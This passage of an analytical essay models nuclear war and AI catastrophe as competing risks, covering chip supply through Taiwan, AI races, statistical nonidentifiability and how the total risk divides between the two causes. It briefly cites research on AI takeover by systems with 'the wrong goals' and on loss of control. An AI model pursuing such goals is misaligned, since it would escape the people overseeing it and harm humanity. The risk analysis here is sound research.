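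Epoch AI concluded that a long closure probably wouldn't seriously disrupt the growth of computing power. The largest direct effect might be on investment from the Gulf states, which is worth tens of billions of dollars a year in an industry that may soon spend over a trillion. Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* puts more weight on the wider economy, because inflation could raise interest rates and make borrowing harder for AI companies. Iran also struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, so data centres are now wartime targets. The AI Futures Project still shortened its AI timelines later in 2026, which suggests the war had caused no serious delay.

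A nuclear exchange far from the chip industry might also leave most of the supply chain intact. The comparison is imprecise, though, because smoke from burning cities could damage harvests worldwide, and frightened governments might close their borders.

A war over Taiwan would set AI back much more, even without nuclear weapons. According to Vision of Humanity, a website that publishes research on peace and conflict, Taiwan recently had 92% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips. A Chinese blockade alone would cut world output by 2.8% in the first year. In Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026), Raymond Greene, who heads the American Institute in Taiwan, warns of economic costs greater than those of the Second World War. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues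 that American leadership in AI depends on Taiwan's suppliers.

Capturing the fabs would not be enough to run them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who warned that an invasion would leave the fabs "not operable" because they rely on constant contact with foreign suppliers and engineers. Even if China took the island without bloodshed, sanctions could cut off the same supplies. Samsung, Intel and TSMC's own plants abroad could take over some of the work, but they have little spare capacity, and moving a chip design to a different manufacturing process takes years.

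Estimates of how long the disruption would last vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum essay, cites one report in which other companies need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion in which world chip production falls to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. In the running example, the 50-year probability of AI catastrophe would be 39.1% if a nuclear war stopped AI completely for 20 months, and 37.5% if it did so for 15 years.

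Most wars over Taiwan would not be nuclear wars, so they don't belong in h₃. A conventional war there would change the AI hazard before any nuclear exchange and raise the nuclear hazard at the same time.

A full exchange between the United States and Russia could destroy the AI industry's main customers and kill many of its researchers. There are few estimates of how long recovery would take. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, an optimistic essay by a contractor for ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after disasters, estimates that Russia could destroy at most 65,300 square kilometres in a first strike, or 3.4% of the world's urban area. It argues that a global collapse is very unlikely and that humanity would almost certainly recover from one.

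Land area is a poor guide to how long a war would delay AI, though, because most of the industry's key sites would fit into a small part of that 3.4%. They might also be targeted deliberately. The same essay quotes the nuclear weapons specialist Jeffrey Lewis, who says that American plans have traditionally targeted the industries that support an enemy's war effort. If Russia's plans are similar, power stations and chip plants would be obvious targets.

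Food shortages could delay AI for longer than the bombing. The essay draws on a climate study whose worst case puts 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere. In the second year, the food available would then come to only about 1,080 kilocalories per person a day, even if people shared it equally, wasted none at home and ate the crops now fed to livestock. Governments facing such a famine would be unlikely to rebuild chip factories. The author considers such a global food shortage improbable, with about a 4% chance after a first nuclear detonation. Most first detonations would not lead to a full exchange, however, so the chance after a full exchange would be much higher.

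### How a war could make AI arrive sooner or go worse

Governments at war sometimes pay for technology that nobody would fund in peacetime, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. A state that thought it could use AI to win the war, or prevent the next one, might seize private data centres, waive safety rules and spend without regard to profit. This is most likely after a limited nuclear exchange that leaves industry intact, or during a conventional war that later becomes nuclear.

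Few people have put a number on this possibility. In an online discussion of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, one participant guessed that an invasion of Taiwan would have perhaps a 20% chance of making transformative AI by 2043 more likely. The participant would put the chance higher for a war that started by about 2030, which would leave time for a government programme to make up for the lost chips, and close to zero for one that started in 2041.

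Even if a nuclear war did not change when advanced AI arrived, it might make developers less careful. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, leaders who recognised the importance of AI in the middle of a war might start secret projects, attack each other's data centres and leave little room for safety research. The essay also says the two sides could sabotage each other so thoroughly that advanced AI came much later. A war could therefore both delay advanced AI and make its developers less careful.

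*AI 2027 versus World War 2027* includes one contributor's worry that war could leave no country with a clear lead in AI. A country well ahead of its rivals can pause development without being overtaken if its AI systems start to show dangerous goals. If the United States lost Taiwan's chips and China caught up, neither would be far enough ahead to do this. China might not catch up, though, because it also depends on Taiwanese chips and would probably lose its remaining access to American ones.

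McAleese argues that agreements to slow down dangerous technologies need a fairly peaceful world, and that a war between great powers could end cooperation for years. A nuclear war might therefore raise AI risk even if it did no lasting damage to the technology. McAleese also warns that people suffering from severe climate change might be desperate enough to try risky technologies. Survivors of a nuclear war might take similar risks with an AI system that seemed likely to restore harvests or rebuild industry.

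### The "derailment" estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the most explicit estimate of the delay. They estimated the probability that AI able to do nearly all valuable human work, for less than $25 an hour, would exist by 2043. They did this by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, one of which was that no war would "derail" progress. For a world otherwise on course for such AI, they gave a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and about a 75% chance that such a war would delay the AI past 2043. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance of derailment, and so a 70% chance of avoiding it.

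Most of the 30% comes from Taiwan. For nuclear war between great powers, they gave a 10% chance of a war and a 70% chance that it would be severe enough to cause the delay, or 7% overall. The 70% is the closest figure to what h₃ requires. It is slightly lower than the 75% for severe wars in general, even though most of those would be less destructive. The two figures may be separate guesses that nobody reconciled.

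Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that they are not experts in war. Their estimate also depends on their expectation that if AI arrived by 2043 at all, it would probably do so in the last few years, so even a short delay would make it miss the deadline. They advise readers who expect AI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment figures substantially. That advice now applies to many more people, since their overall forecast of 0.4% by 2043 looks far too low after the progress of 2025 and 2026. Their assumptions about chips are also in tension, because they multiply probabilities on the assumption that chip production has grown massively, which would probably involve many fabs outside Taiwan, but treat Taiwan as almost irreplaceable when estimating the effect of war.

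The possibility that nuclear war makes AI miss a 2043 deadline has little effect on the estimated risk of AI catastrophe by 2076. If 70% of nuclear wars before the end of 2042 stopped AI until that date, and the hazard of AI catastrophe then returned to 1% a year, its 50-year probability would fall only from 39.3% to 39.1%.

There is hardly any other quantitative evidence. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes AI forecasters for rarely mentioning the chance of a war unrelated to AI, and asks specialists to model the effects of such a war. The existing estimates concern when advanced AI will arrive. None measures how a nuclear war would change the chance that advanced AI goes wrong once it arrives, which is at least as important for h₃.

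### Delay and avoidance

A delay moves some AI catastrophes past the end of the forecast, but it prevents them only if the later attempt to develop AI differs in some way that matters. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders account for this when they extend their forecast to 2100, lowering the chance that war derails AI from 30% to 10%. The longer period leaves more time for wars, but AI development could also stop for decades and still succeed before the end of the century.

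Extending the running example shows the same thing. The periods start at the end of 2026, and the hazard in the middle column returns to 1% per year after the halt.

| AI catastrophe by | War has no effect on AI | War halts AI for 20 years | War ends AI for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2076 | 39.3% | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| 2126 | 63.2% | 60.3% | 51.8% |
| 2226 | 86.5% | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Eventually | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |

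The difference made by a 20-year halt grows to 2.9 points by 2126 and then shrinks towards zero. Of the cases in the table, only a permanent end to AI lowers the eventual risk.

A constant hazard exaggerates this, because it makes catastrophe certain in the long run. In the earlier step-risk example, superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving each year and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe when it does. With a nuclear hazard of 0.5% a year, the probability of AI catastrophe by 2076 is 18.4% if war has no effect on AI and 17.9% if it halts AI for 20 years. The eventual probability is 20% in both cases.

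The eventual probability of AI catastrophe changes only if war affects whether superintelligence arrives or how dangerous it is. In this example, war comes before superintelligence in 9.1% of futures. The eventual probability would be 19.1% if the chance of catastrophe in those futures were 10% instead of 20%, 21.8% if that chance were 40%, and 18.2% if superintelligence never arrived after a war. A forecaster who cares about the distant future should therefore spend less time on the length of the delay and more on whether the post-war world would build AI more safely.

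### Would the extra time help?

The argument that a nuclear war would reduce the risk from AI is that it would delay advanced AI, giving researchers longer to work out how to make it safe. McAleese guessed in 2022 that superintelligence created that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, a 20-year delay would reduce the risk from 50% to about 30%.

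However, McAleese's guess is about years of research, and a nuclear war might stop that research. If safety researchers died or turned to growing food, 20 years could pass with no progress. Some of their work also requires experiments on AI systems similar to the dangerous ones. McAleese expects such work to become more useful as superintelligence approaches, because researchers can then be more confident that they are studying the right techniques. Twenty years without new systems would include few of those more useful years. If governments instead chose to delay AI in peacetime, researchers could keep working.

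A nuclear war might make it easier to agree on limits to AI, because perhaps only one or two countries could still make advanced chips. McAleese worries about the opposite case, in which cheap hardware is so plentiful that many small groups can build superintelligence, because it is harder to get many groups to cooperate. People who had lived through one catastrophe might also take warnings of another more seriously. But if the designs of earlier AI systems survived, the first countries to rebuild their chip factories could catch up quickly, with few safety researchers and strong reasons to distrust each other.

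Which countries recovered first could matter for centuries. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who thinks the most important long-term effect of a nuclear war might be on the values of the civilisation that follows, including whether democracies or dictatorships develop artificial general intelligence. An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe leaves out much of this concern, because a dictatorship that kept full control of its AI would not count as an AI catastrophe under the definition used here, however badly it treated people.

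The essay's author is suspicious of arguments like this, observing that people first claim nuclear war could cause extinction through famine, then turn to effects that nobody can calculate when the calculations make that look unlikely. That is a fair reason not to put a precise number on the effect, but it doesn't show that the effect is small. On the present evidence, I expect a large nuclear war would delay AI, but I would not assume that it would make AI safer.

 

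### Combining different wars

A limited exchange and a full one could have opposite effects, so a forecaster should estimate them separately and then average the results. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the nuclear hazard comes from regional wars that leave the AI hazard at 1% a year. A quarter comes from nuclear wars over Taiwan, which halt AI for five years and then start a race with a hazard of 1.5% a year. The last quarter comes from full exchanges, which halt AI for 30 years before the hazard returns to 1%.

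| Type of nuclear war | Share of the nuclear hazard | AI catastrophe by 2076 if every nuclear war were of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Regional | 50% | 39.3% |
| Over Taiwan | 25% | 40.1% |
| Full exchange | 25% | 36.0% |

The weighted average is 38.7%. The Taiwan figure is higher than the regional one despite the five-year halt, because the race afterwards adds more risk than the halt removes.

If the AI hazard after a full exchange returned at 2% a year instead of 1%, the average would rise only to 38.9%, because few of those wars leave much time before 2076. Raising the AI hazard before any war from 1% to 1.1% a year would take the average to 41.3%. A slightly better estimate of the pre-war AI hazard would therefore improve a 50-year forecast more than a detailed account of the post-war world.

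## Handling causes that raise both risks

Statistical Horizons' *For causal analysis of competing risks* uses heart disease and cancer to explain how shared risk factors can link competing events. Someone who dies of a heart attack is more likely than average to have been a smoker, and so was probably also at higher risk of cancer. In its contrasting example, a marriage ends because one spouse dies, and we can probably learn little from the death about whether the couple would have divorced.

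Nuclear war and AI catastrophe probably share causes, as heart disease and cancer do. Hostility between great powers, for example, could start a nuclear war and could also push governments to develop AI recklessly. A shared cause makes the two risks dependent even if neither catastrophe directly affects the other, so evidence about one is also evidence about the other. Forecasters who ignore this will get the total risk wrong, and even with a long record of catastrophes they could not work out how strong the dependence is.

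### How an AI race could raise both

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a country as racing if its main aim in AI policy is to reach artificial general intelligence before anyone else. A country usually races because it believes the winner will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. This belief raises the AI hazard because a government in a hurry will sacrifice some safety for speed. It also raises the nuclear hazard, because a rival that expects to be dominated has a reason to attack first.

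Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks that racing would increase, including preventive war and a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. They call the five "independent" because someone who rejects the argument for one has little reason to reject the arguments for the others. This does not make the risks statistically independent. If a race raises all five, a future with a high risk of preventive war will tend to have a high risk of AI takeover too.

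*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to show why competitors might race even when they know the danger. A company that speeds up gets the full benefit of arriving earlier and a better chance of winning the market, but it bears only part of the danger it adds, because a catastrophe would also ruin its rivals. In Gan's main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%.

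The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these results are illustrations, not estimates. The model is more useful for showing which incentive contributes most to the race. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. The companies' impatience and disregard for the danger to others would lead them to give up a reduction of only 0.0075, and competition for the market accounts for the rest. Gan also finds that one company slowing down by itself achieves much less than a rule for everyone, and that the safety audits in the White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, because the accord sets no limit on speed.

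Gan models competition between companies and leaves out war. Governments competing for military superiority would have similar incentives, and some of them have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis. They also point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two rivals could disagree about which is stronger. And because so many advanced chips come from Taiwan, a race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

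Specialists disagree about how likely a deliberate preventive war is. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios and judge the probability low in absolute terms. Delaney's 60% chance of a Chinese attack on American AI projects isn't directly comparable, because it is conditional on China expecting to lose almost all its power and includes sabotage well short of war. Burdette and Demelash also think that a country is more likely to start a war to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to stop a rival from getting it. If so, the nuclear hazard would peak once such AI exists, when the AI hazard is probably high too.

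Even if preventive war is unlikely, distrust could link the two risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes an argument by Katzke and Futerman that the race is a "trust dilemma" and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In their view, each country would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other would too, because a race makes both great-power war and loss of control more likely. If they are right, a reliable way to check that a rival had slowed down could reduce both hazards.

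### Causes that raise one risk and lower the other

Some shared causes raise one hazard while lowering the other. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction have little reason to fight a war over it, but may also fail to guard against it. Such complacency would lower the nuclear hazard and raise the AI hazard. Hostile countries that kept sabotaging each other's data centres might do the reverse by making war more likely and delaying advanced AI.

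A cause can also affect only one of the risks. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) think that an "AI cold war" between countries could discourage safety precautions and make armed conflict more likely. They think a race between a government and a private company could also lead to cut corners on safety, but is unlikely to cause an armed conflict directly. So a forecaster who names competition as a shared cause has to specify who is competing.

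A race also shortens the transition, from 69 months to 18 by Gan's figures. At those lengths, a race would raise the chance of a nuclear war during the transition only if it multiplied the yearly nuclear hazard by more than 3.8.

### A calm world and a tense one

Suppose the next 50 years will take place in one of two equally likely worlds, and nobody yet knows which. In the calm world, the hazard of nuclear war is 0.1% a year and the hazard of AI catastrophe is 0.4%. In the tense world, they are 0.9% and 1.6%. Within each world, the two risks are independent and a nuclear war leaves the AI hazard unchanged. The numbers are illustrative, like those in the running example.

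| Over 50 years | Calm world | Tense world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net probability of nuclear war | 4.9% | 36.2% | 20.6% |
| Net probability of AI catastrophe | 18.1% | 55.1% | 36.6% |
| Either event | 22.1% | 71.3% | 46.7% |

Suppose one team publishes the 20.6% for nuclear war, another publishes the 36.6% for AI catastrophe, and a reader combines them as if they were independent. The reader multiplies the chances of avoiding each, 79.4% and 63.4%, and concludes that the chance of at least one catastrophe is 49.6%. The correct figure is 46.7%. Both teams' estimates are right, but in this example the two catastrophes are more likely to occur together than independent risks would be. The chance of both is 10.4%, not the 7.5% that the independent calculation gives, so the reader's total is 2.9 percentage points too high.

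The dependence also means that if no AI catastrophe has happened by the end of the 50 years, the chance that there has been a nuclear war is 16.0% rather than 20.6%. The chance of avoiding AI catastrophe is 81.9% in the calm world and 44.9% in the tense world, so 64.6% of the futures that avoid it are in the calm world, where nuclear war is rare. The absence of an AI catastrophe is evidence that the world is calm, but preventing one would not reduce the chance of nuclear war in this example.

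The average hazards at the start are 0.5% a year for nuclear war and 1% for AI catastrophe, as in the running example, where the total was 52.8%. About half of the drop from 52.8% to 46.7% comes from uncertainty about each hazard separately, which would lower the total to 49.6% even without a shared cause. This happens because raising a hazard by a given amount adds less to a 50-year probability than lowering it by the same amount takes away. The rest of the drop comes from the two hazards being high together.

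### What data on first events cannot reveal

In 1975 the statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved that, without further assumptions, no amount of data on which event came first and when can show how strongly two risks depend on each other.

To see why, imagine 1,000 possible futures with the hazards of the running example, each with two dates written on a hidden card. The first is when a nuclear war would begin if AI catastrophe were impossible, and the second is when an AI catastrophe would happen if nuclear war were impossible. An observer sees only the earlier date and which event it belongs to. By 2076, nuclear war has come first in 176 futures and AI catastrophe in 352, and neither has happened in 472.

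In the 352 futures where the AI catastrophe came first, nobody observes when nuclear war would have begun. Any date after the AI catastrophe is equally consistent with the observer's records. The net probability of nuclear war is 528 in 1,000 if all 352 wars would have begun before 2076, and 176 in 1,000 if none would have. The first case implies a strong dependence between the risks, and the second implies a very different one.

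These extremes are the bounds that the statistician Peterson published in 1976. In the notation used earlier, where F₁ and F₂ are the probabilities that nuclear war and AI catastrophe come first, the net probability of nuclear war P₁ satisfies

F₁(t) ≤ P₁(t) ≤ F₁(t) + F₂(t).

In the running example, P₁ could therefore be anywhere from 17.6% to 52.8%, depending on what share of the futures with an AI catastrophe first would otherwise have had a nuclear war by 2076. Independence implies a share of about 13%, which puts P₁ at 22.1%, near the bottom of the range. If AI catastrophes tend to happen in hostile worlds and the share is 30%, P₁ is 28.1%.

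Bedford and Meilijson (1997), in *A Characterization of Marginal Distributions of (Possibly Dependent) Lifetime Variables*, show that a forecaster cannot choose freely between the bounds at every date. The gap between P₁ and F₁ can never shrink over time, because a war that would have happened by 2051 would also have happened by 2076. For example, someone who puts the net probability at 30% by the end of 2051 must put it at 37% or more by the end of 2076. This rule can catch inconsistent forecasts, but it narrows the range very little.

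Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that for every model with dependent risks, there is a model with independent risks that produces exactly the same data. The independent model uses each event's cause-specific hazard at each moment as the hazard that event would have if the other could not happen.

In the two-world example, tense futures suffer catastrophes sooner, so among the futures where neither event has happened yet, the tense share falls from 50% to 27% over 50 years. The average nuclear hazard in these futures therefore falls from 0.5% to 0.32% a year, and the average AI hazard from 1% to 0.72%, although neither world has become safer. A single world could have independent risks whose hazards fall along the same paths. An observer of a million histories of each kind would see each event come first at the same rates. But the net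 probability of nuclear war is 18.3% in the single world and 20.6% with the two worlds.

A forecaster who assumes independence can make much larger errors. Tsiatis gives an invented example with two causes of death, in which animals that would survive one cause for longer tend to die sooner of the other. For one choice of numbers, an animal exposed only to the first cause has a 67% chance of living to age 4. An analyst who assumed independence would get 30%, even with correct calculations. The independent model would fit the data perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence of independence.

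The theorem does not affect the cumulative incidence of nuclear war or the chance of either event. Both depend only on what happens first, so someone with enough data could estimate them without knowing the hidden dates. The theorem does affect net probabilities and direct effects, as well as any total made by combining two net probabilities, as the reader of the 20.6% and 36.6% did.

### One history and no events

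Medical researchers can sometimes get around the theorem by comparing patients with different characteristics. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which researchers can recover the dependence using data on these characteristics. The conditions are assumptions, for example about how a characteristic changes a hazard.

Another approach relies on an "exclusion restriction", the assumption that some factor affects one risk but not the other. If a drug that acts only on tumours also changed how many patients died of heart disease first, the change could help show how the two diseases were linked. How much researchers can learn depends on how much else they assume. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) assumes no particular form of dependence and shows how to recover only the ratio of two factors' effects. It also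 warns that the bounds are wide and uninformative without restrictions, and that data cannot test the restrictions that narrow them.

*Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about testing. It assumes that the dependence follows one family of formulas and that certain factors affect only one of the risks. Data can then show how strong the dependence is and may even refute the assumptions, though passing the test does not prove them true.

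None of these methods is available for nuclear war and AI catastrophe, because humanity has only one history. Lim and colleagues had 1,682 first events among their diabetes patients, but there has never been an AI catastrophe or a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states. Tsiatis showed that the dependence would remain unknown even with perfect knowledge of when each event comes first, and for these two risks the hazards are also unknown.

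The absence of nuclear war so far is weak evidence about its yearly risk. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, 77 years ago. Even at the tense world's rate of 0.9% a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would be 50%. At the calm world's 0.1%, it would be 93%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a 65% chance. There is even less evidence about AI catastrophe, since the systems that might cause one are only now being built.

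### How much the choice of model matters

When data cannot settle what form a model should take, the forecaster's choice may largely determine the answer. A 2026 comparison by Sepulveda-Jimenez shows how large this effect can be by estimating the probability of an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation within 1,000 years under three hazard structures. In the first, a "time of perils", the danger is high for a limited period. In the second, a competing-risks model, the world moves between stages. In the third, the hazard depends on how technological capabilities and governance develop.

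Sepulveda-Jimenez allowed for shared causes by giving the rates of the different risks a common factor, so that they tended to be high or low together. The models also used extinction forecasts from the 2022 tournament. The median probability of collapse ranged from about 0.01 to about 0.49 depending on the model's structure, and this difference was larger than the uncertainty within any one structure. The forecasts did not resolve the difference, partly because they were about extinction rather than collapse. The parameter relating the two stayed close to its initial assumed value.

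The lowest figure is labelled "post-alignment", which suggests it applies to a world where AI has already been made safe. If so, the figures differ partly because they are estimates of different things. The long horizon also makes the choice of structure unusually important. Two forecasters might agree on a 1% chance of collapse in the next 50 years. If one expects the same hazard to continue and the other expects it to vanish after 50 years, their figures for 1,000 years are 18% and 1%. A 50-year forecast is less sensitive to this choice but still depends on whether the danger rises, falls or varies between worlds.

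### Forecasting with shared causes

The best way to handle a shared cause is to include it in the model and define it by something people could observe before either catastrophe. "High tension" is too vague. A forecaster might call the world tense if, by the end of 2030, the United States and China have no agreement to inspect each other's largest data centres and their forces have exchanged fire. A definition that included a nuclear war would be circular, because it would contain the event it was supposed to help predict.

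The next step is to estimate both hazards within each scenario, calculate the chance of avoiding both events there, and average those chances over the scenarios. In the two-world example, the chance of avoiding both is 77.9% in the calm world and 28.7% in the tense one. The average is 53.3%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 46.7%. Averaging the hazards first would overstate that chance as 52.8%.

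Two scenarios won't capture every shared cause. A reckless leader, for instance, might raise both hazards even in an otherwise calm world, so it is worth reporting results for several strengths of dependence. The next table keeps the net probabilities at 20.6% and 36.6% and varies how often a high nuclear hazard comes with a high AI hazard.

| Chance that the AI hazard is high when the nuclear hazard is high | Either event | Nuclear war, given no AI catastrophe |
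|---|---|---|
| 100% (the two-world example) | 46.7% | 16.0% |
| 75% | 48.2% | 18.3% |
| 50% (independent) | 49.6% | 20.6% |
| 0% (one is high only when the other is low) | 52.5% | 25.1% |

The total changes by less than six percentage points across the table. It depends much more on the probability of the tense world. If that were 25% instead of 50%, the total would be 34.4%, and if it were 75%, 59.0%. To estimate the chance of either event, a forecaster should therefore spend more time on how likely great-power hostility is than on the exact strength of the dependence. The dependence matters more for the conditional probability in the last column.

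Someone who knows only the two net probabilities, and not what causes the risks, can still set limits on the total. With complete overlap, every future that would have had a nuclear war would also have had an AI catastrophe, and the total would be 36.6%. With no overlap, the total would be 57.2%, so a single figure of 49.6% does not show the range of possible totals.

Conditional forecasts can supply some of the missing information. An organisation that surveys forecasters could ask for the probability of each catastrophe in a calm world, in a tense world and overall, along with the probability of the tense world. It could then check whether each forecaster's answers are consistent. If a forecaster gives nuclear war a net probability of 4.9% in a calm world, 36.2% in a tense world and 30% overall, the tense world must have a probability of about 80%. A forecaster who gave those figures but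 called the two worlds equally likely would need to change at least one answer.

A conditional question about the catastrophes themselves is harder to interpret. If a nuclear war broke out at the start of the two-world example, the probability of being in the tense world would rise from 50% to 90%, and the expected AI hazard would rise from 1% to 1.48% a year, even though the war had done nothing to AI. Someone who asked forecasters only "How likely is an AI catastrophe if there is a nuclear war?" could mistake this increase for an effect of the war. To estimate the post-war hazard h₃, the questioner should ask how much the war itself would change the risk from AI, with the level of hostility before the war held fixed.

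## Dividing the total risk between AI and nuclear war

In the running example, the chance of at least one of the two catastrophes within 50 years is 52.8%. There are two reasonable ways to divide that total, one of which attributes a third of it to nuclear war and the other about a quarter.

One way to divide the total risk is to count which event comes first. With the illustrative hazards of 0.5% a year for nuclear war and 1% a year for AI catastrophe, nuclear war comes first in 17.6% of futures and AI catastrophe in 35.2%. The other way is to remove one cause and see how far the total falls. Removing nuclear war leaves the 39.3% net probability of AI catastrophe, and removing AI catastrophe leaves the 22.1% net probability of nuclear war.

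| Percentage points of the total | Nuclear war | AI catastrophe | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures in which this event comes first | 17.6 | 35.2 | 52.8 |
| Fall in the total if this event cannot happen | 13.4 | 30.6 | 44.1 |

The second row adds up to 8.7 points less than the total because, in futures where both events would happen, removing one still leaves the other. Let P₁ and P₂ be the net probabilities of nuclear war and AI catastrophe, and suppose that the two events are independent and that a war leaves the AI hazard unchanged. The chance of at least one event is then P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂, since adding P₁ and P₂ counts the futures with both events twice. Removing nuclear war lowers the total to P₂, a fall of P₁ − P₁P₂. Removing AI catastrophe lowers it to P₁, a fall of P₂ − P₁P₂. The two falls add up to the total minus P₁P₂, and P₁P₂ is 22.1% × 39.3%, or 8.7%.

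These points belong to futures in which either cause alone would have led to a catastrophe. Of the 1,000 futures with hidden dates in the previous section, 87 have both dates within the 50 years. Preventing one catastrophe in those futures still leaves the other, so they don't count toward the reduction from removing either risk alone. Counting first events assigns each of them to the catastrophe with the earlier date, which adds about 42 to the nuclear count and 45 to the AI count.

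The overlap can make up most of the total risk. In the forum example, where biology ends 90% of futures and AI 9%, removing either one lowers the total from 99% to 90%, so each is worth 9 points. Eliminating the other 81 points requires removing both. Measuring the two dangers by removal treats them equally but makes each look minor.

### Making the parts add up

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they divide cases of a disease among its causes. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* gives an example in which smoking accounts for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together account for 51.2%. If smoking is removed first, dust gets the remaining 10.0%, but removing dust first could give a different split. The statisticians Eide and Gefeller therefore proposed averaging each cause's contribution over every possible order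 of removal, which makes the contributions add up to the combined total.

In the running example, removing nuclear war lowers the total by 13.4 points if AI catastrophe is still possible and by 22.1 points if it is not. The average is 17.8 points, and the same calculation gives 35.0 points for AI catastrophe. Both averages are close to the first-event figures because each event comes first in about half of the overlap. In the forum example, the averages are 49.5 points each, while the first-event figures are 90 and 9.

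The average is a fair way to divide the blame, but no policy would reduce the total risk by that amount. The separate figures are more useful to someone who knows the order in which the risks will be removed. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* suggests using them for health programmes introduced one after another. A government confident that others will soon make AI safe, without changing the nuclear hazard, should value preventing nuclear war at 22.1 points.

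### The Taeuber paradox

Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?*, examined two opposite answers to its title question. Cancer then caused nearly 18% of US deaths, about 350,000 a year, so a cure might seem to cut deaths by that much. But everyone dies of something, so in the long run a cure might only replace cancer deaths with deaths from heart disease. Keyfitz called this the Taeuber paradox, after Conrad Taeuber, who had drawn attention to it.

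The right answer depends on how long the people saved from cancer would live before something else killed them, so neither answer is right. At first, nearly all of them would survive. If a cure saved 30,000 people in one month, only about 24 of them would die of another cause that month. Later, they would reach the ages at which heart disease is common. Keyfitz estimated that eliminating cancer would add 2.265 years, or 3%, to the life expectancy of American men at 1964 death rates.

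Later estimates are similar. According to *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* (2013), Americans had a 22% chance of dying of cancer and a 31% chance of dying of heart disease. Eliminating cancer would have added a little over three years to life expectancy, and eliminating heart disease would have added almost four. *The price of curing cancer* (Gandjour, 2021) found that eliminating cancer in Germany would add 3.25 years to life expectancy at birth.

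Preventing nuclear war has the same limitation, which matters more the longer the forecast.

| Length of forecast | Nuclear war comes first | Fall in the total if nuclear war cannot happen |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 17.6% | 13.4 points |
| 100 years | 25.9% | 14.5 points |
| 200 years | 31.7% | 8.6 points |
| 500 years | 33.3% | 0.6 points |

With constant hazards that never end, one catastrophe or the other is certain eventually, and removing nuclear war only delays catastrophe. The average wait for the first catastrophe is 1/0.015, or 67 years, and without nuclear war it would be 100 years. Removing a cause that comes first only a third of the time therefore lengthens the wait by 50%, whereas removing cancer, which causes 18% of deaths, adds just 3% to life expectancy. Removing cancer adds less because human death rates climb steeply with age, so people spared from cancer usually die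 of another disease soon after, while the hazards in the running example stay constant. If AI catastrophe became much more likely soon after the prevented war would have begun, the gain would be closer to the one from removing cancer.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies similar reasoning to human extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1%, assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years. Under the highest of their three risk estimates, each year of life saved cost between $0.125 and $5. When Thorstad set the risk of extinction from all causes at 20% a century, the cost rose to between $50 and $200. At that level of risk, humanity would last about five centuries on average, so preventing a biological extinction would save far fewer years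 of life.

### Where humanity differs from a patient

Humanity might reach lasting safety, whereas no treatment can make a person immortal. *What is existential security?* quotes a calculation by Ord that shows how much difference a steadily falling risk would make. If the risk of existential catastrophe stayed at 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, humanity would have over a 90% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe.

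If both hazards in the running example dropped to zero after 50 years, removing nuclear war would raise the chance of never suffering either catastrophe from 47.2% to 60.7%, and no later danger would reduce that gain. If the hazards stayed constant, the gain would be almost gone after 500 years. The Taeuber paradox therefore applies to humanity only to the extent that the dangers humanity faces continue.

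Whether they will continue is disputed. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of another paper by Thorstad describes the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that a period of high risk, lasting less than 50 centuries, will be followed by a risk below 1% a century. One argument for it is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad doesn't find the arguments convincing, but someone who does should give more weight to preventing the first catastrophe, whichever it is.

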